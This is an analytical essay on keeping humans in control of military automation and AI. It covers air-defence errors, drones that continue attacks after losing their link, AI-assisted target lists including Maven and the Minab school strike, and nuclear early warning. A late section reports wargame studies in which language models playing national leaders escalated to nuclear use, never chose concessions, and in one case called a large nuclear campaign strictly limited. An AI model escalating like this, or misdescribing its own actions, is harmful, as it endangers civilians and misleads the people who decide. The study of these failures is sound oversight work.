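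Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute to make the final decision. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe thought the correct altitude would probably not have settled the matter, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner. It might have helped more to change the standing instruction that every aircraft coming from Iran be treated as an assumed enemy. Crist said his command would correct that instruction.

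A human check was also available, but nobody used it. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing, emitted none of a fighter's radar signals and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. But he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced system, had better information, and he did not share his conclusion.

Afterwards the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

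The crew that fired on the Tornado should have doubted their screen, and the crew of Vincennes should have read theirs more carefully. Training crews to trust their systems either more or less would reduce one of these mistakes but encourage the other. A second source of information would have helped in both cases, such as a headquarters that knew where the Tornados were or a frigate captain who spoke up. Crews need to practise consulting such a source in the time they will have, and other units need to know that they should interrupt.

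If the Vincennes had been fully automatic, whether it fired would have depended on the rules people gave it. A rule to spare any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved Iran Air 655. But Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes too, so a navy might well have rejected that rule.

### What makes automatic defence easier to accept

An automatic defence is easier to accept when it fires at objects rather than people, covers a limited area, has a crew present, and fires at targets with a clear signature. The cases show that each of these conditions protects people only in certain circumstances.

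A weapon that fires at objects can still kill the people inside them. The Tornado's crew died because software classified their aircraft as a missile. Limiting a weapon to objects is reassuring only if crewed aircraft stay out of range or the system can reliably tell them apart from its targets.

A limited area helps because someone can find out beforehand what will be in it. The Tornado followed the published height and speed for its return, but the planners who set them had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were. An army that limits a weapon's area also has to tell everyone else where that area is.

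A crew at the site can notice that a ferry is late or that a neighbouring unit has lost its radio, and can switch the weapon off early enough to prevent a mistaken attack. They are much less likely to stop one in the last few seconds. Their presence therefore helps most if they decide when the automatic mode is on, and leave it on only during a raid.

Whether a signature is clear depends on what else is in the sky. A ballistic missile falls much faster than any airliner flies, but an anti-radiation missile can look like a jet coming in to land. An army could therefore allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles and require human approval for anti-radiation missiles, even on the same battery. The ghost track near Karbala shows that even a clear signature isn't sufficient, because the radar may report one when nothing is there.

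### Crowded airspace and cheap drones

Recent wars have made all four conditions harder to meet. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes an investigation that found that rushed training and failed equipment contributed. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six aircrew all survived. Iran was then attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones at once, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets During Iranian Attacks* (2026).

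These accounts don't show that an automatic mode was to blame, and people make such mistakes without one. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter probably shot down the American F-16 lost near Iran on 4 December 2026. But the confusion that misleads pilots and crews also makes it harder to set safe limits for an automatic weapon.

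With cheap drones, the shortage of time comes from their number rather than their speed. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and comes into view at 5 km takes 100 seconds to arrive, longer than either missile takes from 25 km. That leaves time for a person to approve firing at a single drone. If 20 arrive together, the crew has an average of 5 seconds for each and is again under pressure to use the automatic mode.

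Drones are also harder to recognise than missiles, because many fly at about the speed of a light aircraft and some are the same models that surveyors and farmers use. They attack towns as well as ships, and defenders can't close the area around a town for long. If raids last all night, the crew may leave the automatic mode on for hours. An army with many guns and few people may also have one crew watch several guns from a distance.

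The air base could respond by dividing its airspace. It might allow automatic fire only at small, low objects inside its fence line, where nobody else may fly, and require human approval for everything beyond. The gun would then have less time to stop whatever gets through, and the base would have to accept losing some equipment. It could limit the damage from missed drones by moving fuel and aircraft under cover. If more objects appear in the outer zone than the crew can check, the base needs more people or sensors before it extends the automatic zone.

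### Drones that finish an attack alone

The crew of an automatic gun can at least switch it off, but an operator who loses the radio link to an attack drone has no way to stop it. In Ukraine, both sides constantly jam these links, so developers have built software that takes control of the drone when the signal fails.

In the simplest version, the operator marks a vehicle on the video and the software keeps steering the drone towards it. If the link fails 500 metres from the vehicle and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, the software controls about the last 17 seconds of flight. Because a person has chosen that particular vehicle, the drone resembles a guided missile that the operator can't recall.

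Software can also take over earlier. Ukraine's security service said this happened in June 2025, when it attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in lorries. It said some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and detonated when they reached their assigned targets. The service had an interest in advertising its technology, but its account is plausible because the targets, which people had chosen long before the launch, were large aircraft parked at known places.

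Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U finds and selects its own targets. If that is right, a V2U that loses its signal can attack something no person has seen, while a drone whose operator has already chosen a target continues towards that target. An army that says only that its drones "continue the mission" when the link fails has not explained which of these it means.

Under the checklist for reviewers, a weapon should break off its attack or disable itself when its link fails. Armies have a serious objection, since an enemy could then stop every drone with a jammer. An exception is reasonable if the operator has already marked the target, only seconds remain, and the surroundings were clear when the operator lost the picture. It is much harder to justify if nobody has chosen a target. Under the American directive that the Congressional Research Service describes, a weapon that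 can't finish within its limits must break off or get further input from the operator, so without a link it must break off.

### Limits that can replace the link

When launching the drone is the last human act, the officer's control depends on what they knew at launch and how long it stays true. The drone's limits have to prevent it from acting where or when that knowledge no longer holds.

Time matters most because the other risks grow with it. A drone flying at 50 metres per second can travel at most 1 km in 20 seconds, so it could strike anywhere in an area of about 3 square kilometres. In ten minutes it can travel 30 km, and the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. The officer's information also goes out of date. If there is a 2% chance each minute that a civilian comes close to the target, the chance that this has happened is under 1% after 20 seconds but about 18% after ten minutes.

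A boundary on the map can keep the area small during a longer flight, but only while the drone can determine its position. An enemy who jams the radio link will often jam satellite navigation as well, so jamming can remove both the operator's control and the boundary. An onboard clock doesn't depend on either signal, so a drone should have a time limit as well as a boundary. It should also end its attack if it can no longer determine its position. If it has already marked its target and has only seconds to fly, the time limit may be enough.

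The limit on target types has to prevent a weapon from attacking something else when it can't find its intended target. The interceptor that hit the F/A-18 near Karbala did so after searching for a missile and finding none. A drone that loses sight of a tank in smoke could similarly attack the next vehicle along the road. Testers should remove the marked target partway through an attack, leave a civilian vehicle nearby, and see whether the drone attacks it.

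These limits could make some searches without a link acceptable. The radar-hunting drone searches 40 km of front for six hours. Its launch officer could foresee much more by limiting the search to ten minutes, a few square kilometres of open ground that scouts have just checked, and a type of radar that only armies use. Similar limits would not make it acceptable to send the drone after people, because a soldier can surrender in the last few seconds, and without a link nobody can see the surrender and call off the attack.

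## Overseeing AI-made target lists

Unlike an air-defence crew, the staff who plan an air campaign have days or weeks to choose targets. But they may have thousands to check, so each one can still get very little attention. Decision-support systems can make this worse by producing lists faster than people can verify them.

### From a database entry to a strike

Suppose an army wants to cripple an enemy's navy on the first day of a war, and one possible target is an office building near a harbour. The process often starts with an existing record. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with its own number and an agency responsible for updating the entry, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Mistakes are easiest to catch at this stage. If a satellite picture shows that the navy has moved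 out, an analyst can correct the entry before anyone plans a strike.

Software then combines the record with other sources. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, merges more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Such software may supply a building's coordinates and rank the building against other targets. It may also score people by comparing their contacts and movements with those of known fighters, and everyone above a cutoff goes on the list. Testers can catch errors here by checking a sample of entries, especially those just above the cutoff, against evidence the software didn't use.

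Staff then prepare the nomination by choosing a weapon and estimating the harm to civilians. If the navy's old office is now a clinic, an imagery specialist might notice a queue at the door in a recent picture. Without that picture, the estimate of civilian harm will be wrong too, because the staff will assume the people inside are sailors.

A legal adviser and a commander, usually a three-star officer in American practice, review the result. The lawyer judges the attack on the facts in the file, so if the file describes a naval headquarters, they will probably find the target lawful unless they ask how old the evidence is. Reviewers normally check planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The crew of a distant ship that launches a cruise missile can't see the building, so they are a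 poor last check.

Several groups of people have a chance to catch a wrong entry. But if the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all rely on the same database entry, their reviews amount to little more than one check.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used two systems of this kind in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants.

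Most of the public claims about Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation by the magazine +972, which interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant.

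If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. The review would also have missed most of the errors, because it checked whether the target was a man, and a man the software had wrongly marked would pass.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

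In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, published in 2024, and conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

Nobody disputes that Israel used the systems in the war. The length of the list, the review times and the error rate rest on anonymous sources, and the army has not published records that would settle the matter. The accounts are partly compatible, because a lower cutoff makes the list longer and a longer list leaves less time for each name. But they suggest different remedies. More reviewers would help if reviewers had too little time, but would change little if commanders set loose rules, because a careful reviewer who applies a loose rule correctly will still approve the target.

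### What Maven does

Supporters of Maven often cite a comparison of staff numbers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with only 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which needed more than 2,000. The comparison shows how much labour the software can save but not how many nominations were wrong, and some of those 2,000 were presumably checking the work of others.

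In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. An official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later said that Maven had helped to identify them. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had said so publicly about particular strikes. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published the same year, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then. These figures measure how well Maven recognises objects in pictures, not how well it notices that a database entry is out of date.

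American forces used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March. People familiar with the planning told the Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, partly powered the system. Albergotti says Claude scanned and summarised documents. Officials told Bloomberg that much of the work on target lists, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts, took staff several minutes with Maven.

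Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used advanced AI tools but people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. US procedures require people to vet and approve every target. But the Pentagon has not said who approved particular strikes, and the details of Maven's role come from anonymous sources.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. There is no final count of the dead. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission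 counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd. That implies at least 156 deaths in Minab.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. But a preliminary military investigation found in March that American forces had hit the school by mistake while attacking the base next to it, according to The New York Times (2026). Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated DIA data.

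The school building was once part of that base, which belongs to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 Iranians fenced it off, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Amnesty International (2026) saw people in front of the school in a satellite picture from 1 December 2025.

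At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says targeting officials used satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. But a commercial picture from 2018 shows the painted walls and a soccer pitch, so the age of the pictures may not fully explain the mistake.

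Officers may also have had a more direct warning. Cohen's sources say that, for the sake of "expediency", senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about Iranian targets was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If this is right, commanders chose to go ahead after the software warned them about old data.

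The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. It also found that the United States had acted recklessly, because it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and did not verify the target properly. The US State Department rejected the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence in itself shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

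The mission's account of the cause is not entirely clear. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. But Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission as noting that civil society organisations considered failures of verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. Both could be true if planners believed the commander was in a building they still listed as part of the base.

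There is no published official finding that AI played a part in the strike. The claims that it did come from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target list.

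In all these accounts, the wrong classification was years old and people had failed to correct it. Nobody has shown that an AI system classified the school as military, or that the strike would not have happened without Maven. The officials claim only that some staff trusted the software to make a check it may never have been designed to make. The Pentagon's full report might confirm or refute this, but it appears to have remained unpublished in early December. Officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

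### How approval fails, and how an inspector could tell

A list can be too long for the people checking it. One officer who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. In Iran, several people shared the work and much of it took place before the war, so this figure is not an estimate of the time spent there. An inspector can estimate the actual time per target by dividing the hours staff spent checking by the number of targets, and can then compare it with the time a proper check takes in a trial. A lower rejection rate on longer lists is another possible sign that the list is too long. If reviewers reject 8% of a list of 50 targets but only 1% of a list of 1,000, either the software has improved or the checks have got worse. Planting errors in the list and counting how many the reviewers catch would show which.

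Cutting staff has the same effect as lengthening the target list. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that specialised in preventing civilian harm. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have identified the school.

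Even a reviewer with plenty of time can approve a wrong target if the data is out of date. Suppose that 1% of the sites in a database change from military to civilian use each year. If nobody has checked the entries for eight years, about 77 in every 1,000 will be wrong. If someone checks them all every year, the number should never exceed about ten. An inspector should find out when someone last compared each entry with current evidence, which may be long before anyone last edited it. The inspector can then compare 50 random entries with new pictures. If 77 in 1,000 are wrong, there is a 98% chance that the sample will include at least one wrong entry.

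The inspector should also find out what happens to an analyst's doubts. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review follows. An army can test this by having an analyst record a doubt about a dummy entry and checking whether the doubt reaches the officer who would approve the strike. The note from 2019 apparently did not reach the approving officer.

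Loose thresholds are harder to notice, because reviewers may follow every rule. Suppose a system lists 10,000 people at a strict threshold, and 500 of them, or 5%, are civilians. Commanders want more targets, so they lower the threshold, and the list grows to 20,000 people, of whom 3,000 are civilians. The error rate is now 15% for the whole list but 25% for the 10,000 added names. An army that reports only the overall rate hides the higher error rate among the added names.

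The main sign that someone has loosened the cutoff is a target list that suddenly grows without new intelligence to explain it. The inspector should ask for a dated record of every change to the cutoff and to the number of civilian deaths that commanders will accept. The record should identify who was responsible for each change and include a new check of a sample of the names it added to the list.

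Pressure for speed can lead staff to skip required checks. In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault on Iran, and officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. An inspector can look for checks that staff waived and alerts they dismissed as the deadline approached, but can learn more from what happens to a target that nobody has verified in time. If it stays on the list, the deadline takes priority over the check. A safer procedure removes the target from the list until someone verifies it.

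The last problem is that commanders may approve a list instead of individual targets. A commander may consider carefully whether to destroy the enemy's navy, then approve attacks on 300 buildings at once without considering any particular one. Each of these attacks needs a separate judgement, unlike shots at a group of incoming missiles, because buildings in different towns have different neighbours and histories.

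When a commander approves many targets at once, the records will show the same signature and time for each. The inspector can also pick an entry at random and ask the commander what the building is, how recent the evidence is and which civilians are nearby. The commander should be able to remove that entry without delaying the others, or there will be strong pressure to leave it in. It is not publicly known whether anyone approved the Minab site as part of a batch.

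An army can repeat all of these mistakes if it does not quickly study the first one. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources say nobody had ordered this review for Minab by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers avoid further errors. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the usual review. Even if that was justified, officers who were still choosing targets needed to know within days what had gone wrong, but the investigation took months.

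### The case that such tools can protect civilians

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab. Software can compare old and new pictures of every site on a list and mark those where a wall or an entrance has appeared, which would take human analysts a very long time. It can also search public sources, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which was in Iranian business listings. Several targeting experts similarly suggested to Bloomberg News that an automated check against sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

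The argument for this use of AI is good, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many wrong entries they find, how many they miss, or how often they wrongly flag a military target.

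Software that prepares a target list in minutes instead of hours can give staff more time to check it, but their commanders decide whether they use the time that way. In Iran, commanders appear to have used much of the saved time to attack more targets sooner.

A checking function that can only take targets off a list may lead people to check less themselves, just as software that can only block a weapon might. Even before Palantir added these functions to Maven, some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to catch stale information, and they may rely on it more now.

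An army could measure the checker's benefit without attacking anything by running it over the existing database. Analysts would then investigate every entry it flags, to see how many alerts are correct, and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many wrong entries it misses. The army would also have to stop commanders from dismissing alerts in bulk, as they reportedly did before the war. For example, a flagged target could come off the list automatically and return only after a named officer confirms, from recent evidence, what the building is now.

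## Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way may have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch, and nobody can recall a missile launched by mistake. This leaves less room for doubt than a commander has with a target list, where a doubtful entry can be taken off until someone has checked it. Several nuclear-armed states have promised that a person will make the launch decision, but the promise covers little about what that person will know or how long they will have.

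### From a sensor to the president

American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missile minutes later, when it comes over the horizon. Officers at a warning centre in Colorado compare the satellite and radar data and judge whether the attack is real. If it might be, senior commanders join a call with the president, describe what is happening and set out responses that planners prepared long before. The president can choose one without anyone else's agreement. The president then proves their identity with a code, and the order goes to the crews who launch the missiles.

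A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose officers need 5 minutes to detect and assess the attack, calling and briefing the president takes another 5, and missile crews need 10 to receive the order and launch their own missiles clear of the attack. The president then has 10 minutes to decide. If the attack comes from a submarine near the coast and takes 15 minutes, the president has no time to decide, because the other steps already take 20.

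This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Submarines at sea would survive, so the president could wait, find out what had happened and retaliate later. Much of the time pressure therefore comes from the choice to keep the option of launching quickly.

### Where AI could enter the chain

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that existing warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, said at a symposium that the Pentagon is integrating AI while it modernises its nuclear forces and communications, according to Defense Daily.

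AI could do four jobs before a launch decision:

- Warning software could judge whether a bright spot is a missile engine or reflected sunlight.
- Data fusion software could merge satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture.
- Communications software could find a working route for an order when an attack has cut the usual ones, or spot a forged message.
- Planning software could work out which weapons can reach which targets and draft options for the president.

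None of this software could launch a weapon, but it could affect what the president believes, which options they see and whether their order reaches the crews. An error could therefore contribute to a mistaken launch even if the president makes the decision freely.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computer, and screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected an attack.

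On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the number kept changing suddenly, and different command posts saw different numbers. The sensors had again detected nothing. A cheap computer chip had failed and was inserting wrong digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

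The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

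Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The computer could compare a flash with its description of a missile, but it had no information about why or how a government would start a nuclear war.

Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong. A real attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres, and he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. He could not launch anything himself, but reported to people who could. Soviet commanders would probably have wanted confirmation from the radars before they launched, so he may not have been the last person who could have prevented a launch. Much of the story rests on interviews he gave years later.

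In the American cases, the officers needed less insight because they had a second source of information, the sensors themselves, which contradicted the screens. Data fusion could remove this protection by merging everything into a single score, such as "attack, 97% likely". If the officers had seen only that score, they might not have noticed that the radars showed nothing. A warning display should therefore keep each sensor's report visible, however good the combined score is.

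### Why four successes prove little

People caught all four of these alarms, but four cases are too few to show that people always will. Someone who catches 47% of such alarms has a 5% chance of catching four in a row. The two alarms in June 1980 also had the same cause, and if we count them as one, someone with a catch rate of 37% would have the same 5% chance of catching all three.

The cases are not a fair sample either. Governments keep many warning records secret, so outsiders don't know how many alarms there were or how staff handled them. If someone had mistaken a false alarm for a real attack, the resulting war might have left few people alive to study the case.

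The mistakes were also fairly easy to notice. An attack of five missiles is odd, and numbers that jump about suggest a broken machine. A learned system might produce a false attack with a plausible size and flight paths, because it has learned from simulated attacks. Experiments on human checks suggest that people do worse when errors are rare and when they can't check the answer against something else. A nuclear warning could involve both problems.

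### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order a response. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter, often known as the "Dead Hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. According to people who worked on it, the leadership would activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and communication links to the military leadership had failed, a small crew in a deep bunker received the authority to launch. The crew could launch rockets that flew over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

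Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was, and some describe a machine that could launch by itself. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed several people involved, concluded that the Soviet Union had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, in an analysis reported by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti, also say that Perimeter could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. The evidence for a human crew in the 1980s is fairly good, but there is much less evidence about the present system, which the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 was still on duty.

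Even with a crew, the human check may have been weak. The officers in the bunker would have had only the sensor readings and no one to call for a second opinion. They would have been in much the same position as the officer who clicks "approve" on a box drawn by software, but their approval would have launched an entire nuclear arsenal.

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate may launch as soon as a warning arrives, while one who trusts Perimeter can wait to see whether any warheads explode. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the sensors working and on somebody remembering to switch the system off after the crisis.

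Automation could also be used to make threats. Schwartz and Horowitz gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. In one version people controlled the strike, and in the other a computer would respond automatically. Fakti reports that members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe the automated threat, and that the politicians were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence.

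Most participants did not change their position. But the result gives governments a reason to automate, or to pretend they have, since a threat can work even if the machine does not exist. A promise to keep humans in control makes such threats less believable, which may be one reason some states avoid precise promises.

### Language models as crisis leaders

Staff might ask a language model to summarise a crisis or suggest responses, though nobody in the public debate seriously proposes letting one launch missiles. Researchers have studied how these models behave by having them play national leaders.

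In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model run eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual safety training. Those models are now several generations old.

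Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of nuclear superpowers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Their options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers ranking their severity. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

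The game also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew this was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. The percentages are out of 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached at least the threat of strategic strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
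|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme. In one case, it had chosen a large nuclear campaign and described it as strictly limited. Gemini chose full nuclear war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

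GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. Every model had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none used any. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

### What the game shows about an adviser

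The prompts probably explain part of this. Payne told the models that they led rival superpowers, and gave one of the leaders a reputation for unpredictability. In some scenarios, backing down could lose the country its allies or bring down the regime, and every game had a winner. A model that treats the game as a contest may sensibly refuse to back down, just as a person may take risks in a board game that they would never take in office.

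The study also had no human players in the same game. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in the past faced real consequences, unlike the models in the game. For a closer comparison, he cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who put language models and national security experts through the same kind of crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

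The deadline result is suggestive but not conclusive. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. The number of games is also small. A model with a 19% chance of reaching full nuclear war in each game would have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all 14, so Claude's record of zero does not show that it never would. Newer models have since replaced all three, and they might behave differently.

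Prompts can also make a model less likely to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. An army that sets up its system carefully can benefit from this, but a hurried officer who phrases the question differently may get more dangerous advice without knowing that the wording made the difference.

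A president could ignore a model that recommends a nuclear strike, so the rates in the table are not estimates of how often using such a model would lead to war. But people often follow advice when they are unsure, as the experiments with cadets and students showed.

The missing concessions may matter more to a president than the nuclear strikes. An adviser that never suggests a concession can mislead a leader into believing that every remaining option is military, even if it recommends nothing reckless. The game doesn't show whether a model would leave out concessions if staff asked it to list all the options, but this is easy to test. Testers should give the model the same crisis with and without a deadline, from both countries' points of view and in several wordings. If changing only the wording changes its advice, staff shouldn't use the model in a real crisis.

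### What states have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by the leaders of the two countries. The statement is not binding and includes no way to check compliance. It covers only the decision itself, so either country could let AI produce the warning of an attack and draft the options for responding.

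The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022 by promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise to the warning and briefing that precede a decision. In July 2024, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed a law that would make almost the same wording official American policy (Congressional Record, 2024).

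The law that Congress passed that December is weaker. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy of the text, says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decisions. It does not mention keeping a human in control of the information that reaches the president. It also supports using AI in early warning networks, secure communications and planning.

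The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 contains a stricter rule. According to Liang, it would prohibit the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not for nuclear targeting; a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use. Lawyers might disagree about whether software that recommends a launch is being used "for" the decision. If it isn't, the president could still order a launch on a machine's recommendation, although the machine could not give the order itself.

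This prohibition is not yet law. The House passed its own version of the bill in July, while the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's text, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from both chambers were still working on a compromise on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) warns that the final rules on autonomous weapons may differ substantially from both drafts. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire. The ban would probably return, because Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its text, is in line to chair the committee.

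The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions are not binding. They show what most states want, but nearly all of those states have no nuclear weapons.

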